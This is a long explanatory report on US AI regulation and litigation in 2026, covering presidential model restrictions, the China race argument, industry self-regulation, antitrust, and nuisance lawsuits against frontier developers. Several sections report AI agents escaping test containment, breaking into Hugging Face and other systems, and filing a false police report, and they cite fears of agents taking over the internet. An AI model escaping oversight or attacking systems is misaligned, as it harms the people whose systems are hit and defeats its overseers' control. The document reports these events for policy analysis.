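According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, Meyer and Sitaraman also argue that "presidential regulation" is less accountable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. An agency making an ordinary rule has to identify the statute that permits it, publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can strike the rule down. A private deal between the White House and a developer skips these steps, so the public has no formal say, whether people think the government asked for too much or too little. The deal can also change within days, so it protects the public poorly and makes it hard for the company to plan.

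Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system, because it is arbitrary and works only after the fact.

Unlike the Cato writer, Conner concludes that if officials can abuse their power because no law limits it, Congress should pass one that does. He wants a statute that gives the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. The FRONTIER Act has some of these limits, since its suspension orders expire and the company can demand a quick hearing.

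The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Cato writer's main complaints are that officials don't have to publish their reasons, meet a set threshold or allow an appeal, and a statute could require all three. The writer also thinks defining the government's role is as urgent as defining the industry's.

A statute would not remove all the danger, though. A company that needs approval for its next model has a good reason not to sue over the current one. Unless Congress also limited the existing export controls, officials could use whichever power had fewer safeguards. Conner therefore wants the safeguards to apply whatever authority an administration uses. The argument from liberty is much weaker against audits or published safety plans, because these do not let an official hold back a model.

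### The lead over China

A statute with good safeguards could still slow American companies down. If Chinese developers such as DeepSeek overtook them as a result, the most capable models would come from companies that no American voter, judge or regulator can influence, and Americans would have less control over AI development than they had before the statute.

House Speaker Mike Johnson has used a version of this argument against an emergency moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. Sam Raus, a writing fellow at the advocacy group Young Voices, argues that a ban would deprive the United States of better models for defending itself against cyberattacks. He favors enforcing existing laws on hacking, fraud and privacy, and filling the gaps with narrow rules.

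How much a limit reduces the American lead in AI depends on what it delays. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese companies and a law makes every new model wait 30 days for a review. If developers keep working during the review, each model comes out a month late, so the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If a law instead halves the speed of American development for a year, American companies make six months of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, which eliminates the lead.

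So the argument is strong against a long pause, such as the one Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose, but weak against audits, incident reports or a short review. It also assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress may depend on copying American models, for example by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If so, slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too.

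The June restrictions were closer in length to the 30-day review. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, worried about foreign sales as well as development. The administration often cites competition with China, but its restrictions gave foreign businesses that lost Fable 5 overnight a reason to consider a Chinese model that Washington cannot switch off.

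Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts part of the argument. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. But he supports a slowdown if the United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China and protects its models from theft and unauthorized distillation. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

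An agreement with China would weaken the argument, but there is little sign of one. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep China out of global governance. Neither government signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

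### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies can act without waiting for a vote. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that standards developed by people in the industry can adapt as the technology changes, and that licensing tends to protect companies already in the market.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

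Amodei, who signed that statement, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to set standards together while legislation is under way, because laws take time. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him.

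Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with Trump on September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. California took about nine months to pass SB 53, so the accord is good evidence that companies can move faster than legislators. But its four layers of controls and audits, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, do not limit the speed of development, which was the point of the essay. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who signed the accord, called the fears behind the essay a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

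The most developed defense of the accord is in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and they can change their methods as models change. Audits may find problems before anyone is hurt. Because the promises are public, the FTC could treat a broken one as deception. After an accident, the audit records would help a court tell carelessness from bad luck.

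The same article acknowledges several gaps. A new company that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it, and no agency is responsible for deciding whether a company's controls are "robust". A company also cannot know whether a good audit would protect it from export controls.

Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, later signed the Paris call, which commits them to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

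### The antitrust obstacle

A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in August and September. Agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally riskier. Federal antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

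FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from competitors. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

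The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to coordinate. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 FTC and Justice Department policy that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That policy would probably cover a warning about a flaw in a test environment. It does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. The Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it.

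The department's approval would not stop a private lawsuit, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. One suit is already pending. On September 21 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). These members of the public are using existing law to try to keep AI development fast. Only Congress could reliably protect a slowdown agreement from such suits, so the companies would need legislation for the part of self-regulation that Amodei considers most urgent.

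### Whether self-regulation forestalls law

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, thinks voluntary limits mostly serve to keep lawmakers away. In *Slippery slop*, she writes that Meta began a series of measures to oversee its own conduct in 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She told NPR that the White House accord was "laughably toothless", according to WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). When Trump announced the accord, he presented it as a reason not to add regulation, which gives her view some support.

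Her history does not show that voluntary limits always block binding ones. Several frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, and SB 53 then made the practice mandatory. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to write its steps into law. But until that happens, a company can back out, as Anthropic did when it reworked its safety commitment.

Khan and Amodei both cite bank supervision, in which government examiners monitor risk from inside a bank, but they disagree about who should employ the examiners. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its government supervisors, while under Amodei's first step a company hires its own evaluators. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Evaluators with inside access could still find problems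 that an outside auditor would miss, but the company decides whether to renew their contract.

Critics on the left and right also object that the slowdown's main advocate could profit from it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A common limit on the pace of development could make it harder for rivals to catch up. This conflict of interest doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set the limit.

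Amodei himself has moved toward binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI may speed up its own development.

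## Can a court stop AI development before harm occurs?

Amodei's legislation would need a vote in Congress, but a judge can act on the request of a single plaintiff. Since May 2025, a Hawaii lawyer, four nonprofits and the attorneys general of Florida and California have asked courts to restrict AI developers. The boldest request is for an order to stop building more capable models altogether.

Courts sometimes step in before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in immediate danger from her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility and had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In her request, *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she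 also asked that OpenAI make sure he had not opened new accounts.

That case involved one dangerous user and one likely victim, and OpenAI lost only one customer because of the order. A freeze on AI development would cost billions of dollars, and nobody can say who would be hurt without it, or when. A plaintiff seeking a freeze must meet several legal tests.

### Standing

In federal court, a plaintiff who wants an injunction has to show that a future injury is likely and will affect them personally. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe shares that fear with the rest of the public. An injury that many people share can count if it is concrete, but federal judges tend to see a widely shared worry as a disagreement about policy.

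The Constitution's limits on who can sue apply only to federal courts, and each state sets its own rules. In California, standing depends mostly on the statute the plaintiff uses. The state's Unfair Competition Law requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In a 2023 case that the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organization meets this requirement if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the time did not go into the lawsuit itself. A nonprofit that already worked on AI safety could plausibly meet that test.

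Attorneys general can sue even more easily because they don't need to have suffered a loss themselves. In its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office only had to state that it had investigated and found that the case served the public interest.

A defendant can sometimes move a case from state to federal court. This does not help the defendant much on standing, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks standing must send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

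### Ripeness

A dispute is ripe when the facts have settled enough for a judge to decide a definite question. Judges also consider how much waiting would harm the parties. Unlike standing, which concerns whether a particular plaintiff can sue, ripeness concerns whether it is too early for anyone to sue.

Ripeness is a problem for a suit over a model that does not exist yet. Nobody knows what the model will be able to do or how its developer will contain it, so the judge would have to rule based on guesses. Plaintiffs can respond that waiting could be disastrous if the harm is irreversible. They can also point to past conduct, such as how a company tested its last model, and ask for an order about how it tests the next one.

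### What counts as a public nuisance

Under California law, a public nuisance affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. It is usually unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. The defendant must also have created or helped create the nuisance.

A judge can stop a nuisance that has not happened yet, but normally only if the harm is highly probable. A good precedent for AI plaintiffs is a case about a chemical-waste landfill in Wilsonville, Illinois, which sat above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground could sink and cause the chemicals to leak or explode. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste before any of this had happened. In a separate opinion, one judge wrote that courts should require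 less certainty of harm when the possible harm is more serious.

That opinion closely fits the argument about AI catastrophe, but it was not the court's holding, and Illinois decisions don't bind judges elsewhere. The experts in Wilsonville could also describe how that landfill would fail, whereas experts on AI disagree about how a future model would cause a disaster and how likely it is.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

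Lawsuits take years, so a plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction to stop a model before the case is decided. Before granting one, a federal judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether the plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, which side would suffer more from the wrong decision, and what the public interest requires.

A federal court won't order a freeze unless the harm is probable, however severe it would be. Suppose the evidence convinced a judge that training the next model carried a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm of $10 billion might be more than a short freeze would cost, but the request would fail because a 1% chance doesn't make the disaster probable.

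California's test has more room for this argument. A judge there weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Officials have an extra advantage when they sue under a statute that authorizes injunctions, such as the Unfair Competition Law. If they show a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the public would suffer more than the defendant. A defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs both sides' harm. OpenAI could easily show such harm from an order to stop developing models, but it would struggle to do so for an order to secure its test environments.

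California also normally requires private plaintiffs who win an injunction to post a bond that would cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. Public bodies are exempt. If the injunction froze AI development at several of the world's most valuable companies, a judge who applied the rule literally could set a bond that no nonprofit could afford.

### Whether elected officials should decide

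Federal courts refuse to decide "political questions", which the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. OpenAI invoked this rule in its motion to dismiss a Hawaii lawsuit, arguing that the claims against it were general policy grievances that depended on "policy choices and value determinations", according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

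State courts have their own rules for declining cases. In California, a judge can decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy or doing a regulator's job. A claim seeking a freeze on the whole AI industry would likely qualify, because the judge would have to decide how capable AI should be, who measures it, and when the freeze ends, and then supervise it for years.

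Both sides can cite SB 53. Developers can argue that the legislature considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure rather than impose limits. Plaintiffs can reply that the statute leaves existing remedies in place, and that judges in nuisance cases have always had to weigh an activity's harm against its value.

### How far a state court's order reaches

A court with authority over a company can generally order it to stop an activity anywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so an injunction from a California judge would still apply if they moved their training to another state. A court elsewhere has much less authority over what they do outside its own state. An order binds only the defendants and the people who act with them, not a rival that nobody has sued.

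### The four cases

| | Hunt | Florida | Nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | May 6, 2025 | Suit in June 2026; motion for an injunction on September 28 | November 12, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Court | Federal, Hawaii | State, Highlands County | State, San Francisco | State, San Francisco |
| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI | OpenAI |
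| Main claims | Public nuisance, product liability, negligent design | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance |
| Order sought | No OpenAI products in Hawaii until it adopts safety measures | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; limits on ChatGPT | No models more capable than each company's best current one | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and repayment of profits |
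| Status on December 5, 2026 | Dismissed in September 2025 with permission to try again; amended that October | No reported ruling on the motion | No reported ruling | No reported ruling |

SpaceXSI is the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In October, eight other states requested a limit that would let OpenAI develop self-improving models only if it ensured that they were aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

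### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer, sued OpenAI, representing himself, after trying for two years to get AI bills through Hawaii's legislature. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explains that he wanted a pause until OpenAI kept past promises, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research. His evidence was mostly public statements, including warnings by OpenAI's leaders and criticism from safety researchers who had left.

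OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

Judge Jill Otake dismissed Hunt's lawsuit against OpenAI on September 17, 2025, because he lacked standing. Her order, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025), italicizes the words "could", "may" and "potential" in his allegations, such as that Hawaii's professional jobs could face disruption and that AI systems may misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She held that these harms were too speculative, and that Hunt had not shown how they would affect him differently from other residents. He had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, and that Hawaii's own courts accept this. She replied that federal courts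 have stricter standing requirements.

Otake also found that the order Hunt wanted would not fix the problem, because other companies with similar systems could stay in Hawaii even if OpenAI left. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases although no single rule would stop global warming. Otake answered that Congress had specifically authorized that kind of challenge, and it has authorized nothing similar for AI.

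Otake did not decide whether developing AI can be a public nuisance, and she did not address the political question argument or ripeness. She let Hunt rewrite four of his five claims, but not the one based on the state's duty to protect natural resources, because OpenAI is not part of the state. Hunt filed a revised complaint and again asked for an injunction. OpenAI replied that the harms had not yet happened and that an order against one company would still not prevent them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

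Other federal judges have been just as unreceptive. Otake quotes a California judge who in 2024 dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity, reminding the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

The dismissal is strong evidence that suing in federal court as a worried citizen won't work, but much weaker evidence about the three later cases, which are all in state courts. Hunt also filed his complaint before the Hugging Face break-in, so he had no example of OpenAI's systems attacking anyone. A company that has been attacked could show a concrete injury, but to get an injunction in federal court it would also have to show that it was likely to be attacked again.

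### Florida's motion

OpenAI tried to move Florida's lawsuit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier then filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. Most of its requests concern ChatGPT, including keeping minors in Florida off the service, stopping OpenAI from calling it safe, and stopping the chatbot from drawing out conversations to keep people engaged, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The broadest request would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval.

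*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's evidence for that request is a series of incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, the attack on RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Florida argues in its motion that the state's consumer law requires it to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by showing that it will probably win. If the judge agrees, Florida would not have to prove that irreparable harm is coming.

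The weak point in the state's request is the connection between its evidence and Florida. The state describes harm to Floridians from conversations with ChatGPT, which an order about the chatbot would address. The rogue agents mostly attacked organizations elsewhere, during OpenAI tests that were not a consumer service. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that injunctions under this law are "effective throughout the state" and casts doubt on whether one could control development outside it. The judge could probably keep a new model from Florida customers, but OpenAI could still train it in California and use it there.

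OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It had announced the pause on September 25, three days before Florida filed. Voluntarily stopping the conduct does not usually end a lawsuit, because the company could start again once the case was over. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, so even if the judge grants it, OpenAI will have trained for weeks without outside approval.

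### The nonprofits' suit

Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five companies, which partly answers Judge Otake's point that companies left out of a lawsuit could carry on. They filed in a California court under a California statute, so they avoid the federal standing rules, but they still have to show that they lost money or property.

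The groups' legal theory relies on the word "unfair" in the Unfair Competition Law. One way to prove that a practice is unfair is to show that it violates a policy the legislature has adopted. The groups name three such policies: developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorized access (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The statute also lets a judge act before an unfair practice begins, because it covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in one. The groups cite another California law that prevents a developer from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

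Their evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in, and they say AI agents have also gained access to government databases and submitted a false police report (full statement in the Orlando Advocate). The rest of their evidence is largely warnings from the companies themselves, which they say put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on disaster and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

The order they want would ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model. An injunction has to tell the defendant clearly what it may not do, so this one would need a measure of capability, which is hard to define because a new model might be better at chemistry and worse at hacking. The order would also preserve the leading company's advantage over the other four, while developers outside the case, including those in China, could catch up with all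 five.

The companies had not answered in court when the suit was announced, and Meta declined to comment. Their arguments will probably be similar to OpenAI's in Hawaii, except for the one about federal standing.

### California's suit

Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court over a break-in that had already happened. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safety protections from models it knew could hack, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI was telling the public at the time that it ran such tests under strict control. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable".

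According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could still help answer the objection that the harm is speculative, because a judge who doubts that AI will end the world could easily believe that OpenAI will lose control of an agent again.

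The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents into other people's computers. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of testing unsafely. As Bonta phrases it, the second claim requires him to argue only that careless testing has too little social value. Arguing the same about AI development would be hard in a state whose budget depends on it.

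OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable but a poor legal defense, since a factory cannot excuse its pollution by pointing to other factories. It might, however, persuade a judge that the problem needs a rule for the whole industry. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about the incidents. The state could demand that information if the case goes ahead.

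Of the four cases, this one has the best chance of producing an injunction. The plaintiff does not have to show a loss, the harm has happened and will probably recur, and the judge could fix much of it by ordering better containment and monitoring. Because those measures could fix much of the harm, the case is unlikely to stop development. Evidence of frequent break-ins supports an order to test safely, but a freeze would require evidence that no amount of safe testing would be enough.

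### The companies' own warnings as evidence

AI executives have been unusually willing to say that their products could be catastrophic, and a plaintiff can use a defendant's own statements against it, even though courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay. Florida's motion quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "broader interventions are required", and Altman, who told the UN Security Council that the company should hold off on training without "an extremely strong case" that it can keep the results under human control. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The state concludes that the defendants have asked the government to restrain them.

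The nonprofits cite Anthropic's November 10 filing with securities regulators, in which the company warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also cite a 2023 interview in which Musk said that AI could destroy civilization. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, they quote David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who called the risks far larger than a nuclear meltdown. Robinson had already left OpenAI when he said this, so the hearsay exception for a defendant's own statements may not cover it, and the groups may need him to testify.

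These statements are strong evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which makes it hard for them to call a disaster unforeseeable. The statements are weaker evidence that a disaster is probable. An executive's estimate is an opinion about AI in general, often without a time frame, and securities law encourages companies to list every serious risk before they sell shares. A judge would want experts to explain how a particular model might escape control and how likely that is.

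OpenAI's best answer is that Florida has misread the request. Its spokesperson said that governments should set safety standards for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Asking for a law that binds every competitor is different from asking a judge in Highlands County to stop one of them. OpenAI also argues that judges should leave the matter to elected officials. Its call for industry-wide standards weakens that argument only if those officials never act. Hunt said in 2025 that he was uncomfortable leaving the decision to a Congress that had done nothing about AI.

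If an executive's honest estimate of risk becomes the main evidence in a lawsuit, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates, and the public will know less about the risks.

### Lead paint, opioids and climate change

Governments have brought public nuisance claims against whole industries before, with mixed results. The cases over lead paint, opioids and climate change show which arguments judges accept.

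Lawsuits over lead paint had opposite outcomes in two states. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a jury's verdict against three manufacturers. It held that the state had not shown interference with a right that belongs to the public as a whole, and that the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. In California, ten cities and counties won. An appeals court held in 2017 that the companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger, regardless of who controlled the paint afterward. The court limited their liability to houses built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the lawsuit began.

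In the opioid cases, companies agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion, but judges disagreed over whether nuisance law applied. Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute had replaced nuisance claims of this kind. San Francisco, however, won against the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2022. A federal judge found that Walgreens had filled suspicious prescriptions for years without investigating them properly, and the company later paid $230 million.

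The winning plaintiffs could show that the defendant itself had done something wrong, apart from selling a product that other people misused. This favors California's case against OpenAI, which ran the agents on its own computers and could have shut them down. It is less helpful to plaintiffs who fear that a terrorist will use a model to build a weapon, because that looks more like the Oklahoma case. The California lead paint ruling could still help them if they proved that a company had promoted a use it knew to be dangerous. The nonprofits and Bonta also rely on California law, which has been among the most favorable to nuisance plaintiffs.

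The climate cases most closely resemble a request to freeze AI development. In 2004 eight states, New York City and several land trusts asked a federal judge to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power producers and lower the cap every year. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2011, in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, because Congress had given the job of regulating these emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, even though the agency had not yet set limits. The justices also thought an expert agency was better equipped for the job than individual judges.

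State and local governments now sue oil companies under state law instead, mostly for deceiving the public about climate change, and they ask for money rather than a cap. Hawaii's supreme court let Honolulu's suit go ahead in 2023. The federal government sued the state of Hawaii in April 2025 to prevent a similar case, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the federal suit in April 2026 in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). The state's case can now proceed in its own courts, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026). These rulings decided whether and where the cases could continue, not whether the oil companies were responsible.

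AI developers cannot yet use the power companies' defense, because no federal statute assigns frontier AI to an agency. Passing such a statute might give them that defense. Plaintiffs who won lead paint and opioid suits got money for damage that had already happened, and the state and local climate suits also ask for money. None of these plaintiffs stopped an industry from making its next product.

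### The ruling that would settle it

The nonprofits' suit directly raises the question of whether a judge can treat building a more capable model as an unfair practice or a nuisance before that model has hurt anyone. Bonta could win everything he wants without the court settling that larger question, because past break-ins alone are enough for a judge to order OpenAI to test safely. A ruling for Florida would interpret Florida's consumer law and have little force elsewhere.

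The companies will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case. As in the Garcia case, a win for the plaintiffs at that stage would mean only that their theory is possible. A decision on a preliminary injunction would be more informative, because the judge would have to weigh the evidence of danger against the harm a freeze would cause. Either side could appeal it immediately. In California, an order that forbids something normally stays in force during the appeal, so a freeze could take effect before a higher court reviewed it, unless that court suspended it.

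Unlike a trial judge's decision, a published opinion from California's Court of Appeal would bind every trial court in the state unless the state supreme court disagreed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. If the appeals court held that a serious risk is enough for a court to act before harm occurs, any California prosecutor with power to enforce the Unfair Competition Law could ask for limits on the next model. If it held that the harm must be probable and specific, plaintiffs could get only orders about how companies test and safeguard their models, and a general freeze would have to come from a legislature.

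## Do lawsuits and disclosure laws change what developers do?

AI companies have changed some of their products and practices while the cases over their future models are undecided. Several changes came soon after a lawsuit or a new statute, but timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused them. A company might also have wanted to end bad publicity or thought the change was right.

In the table, "strong" means a settlement, court order or statute requires the change. "Moderate" means the company acted voluntarily soon after legal pressure over the same conduct. "Weak" means the company had an obvious reason of its own to make the change or was already doing the same thing.

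| Change | Legal pressure beforehand | Link to law |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, late 2025 | Families' lawsuits, an FTC inquiry, a bill in Congress | Moderate |
| ChatGPT gets parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine lawsuit, the same FTC inquiry | Moderate |
| Anthropic pays authors $1.5 billion and destroys pirated files | A class action | Strong |
| Developers publish safety frameworks | SB 53, though several had published them years earlier | Weak for publishing, strong for the duty to follow them |
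| OpenAI pauses some training in August and September 2026 | Florida's lawsuit, which had not yet asked for a halt | Weak |
| Meta limits teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook | A settlement with 51 attorneys general | Strong |

### Chatbots and minors

In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company announced a ban on open-ended conversations between its characters and users under 18. The FTC had demanded information from the company a month earlier, and senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). It settled Garcia's case and four others the following January. The terms were not available when the settlement became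 public, so outsiders could not tell whether it required the company to keep the ban.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and a new owner could drop its voluntary ban. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition reserved its right to object but had not yet opposed a sale. The lawsuits probably hurt the company, but Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that it also had serious trouble earning revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties over voluntary commitments, using Character.AI as its example.

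Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. Within a week, the company announced parental controls, one of the measures the couple had asked the court to order, and it released them on September 29. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and can get an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI might have built these controls anyway, but the lawsuit probably led it to release them sooner.

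A new safety feature does little if few people use it. During the Meta trial in August 2026, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting a "Take a Break" feature that very few teenagers had turned on, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). ChatGPT's controls could have the same weakness because they work only for families that link their accounts.

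### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain any model.

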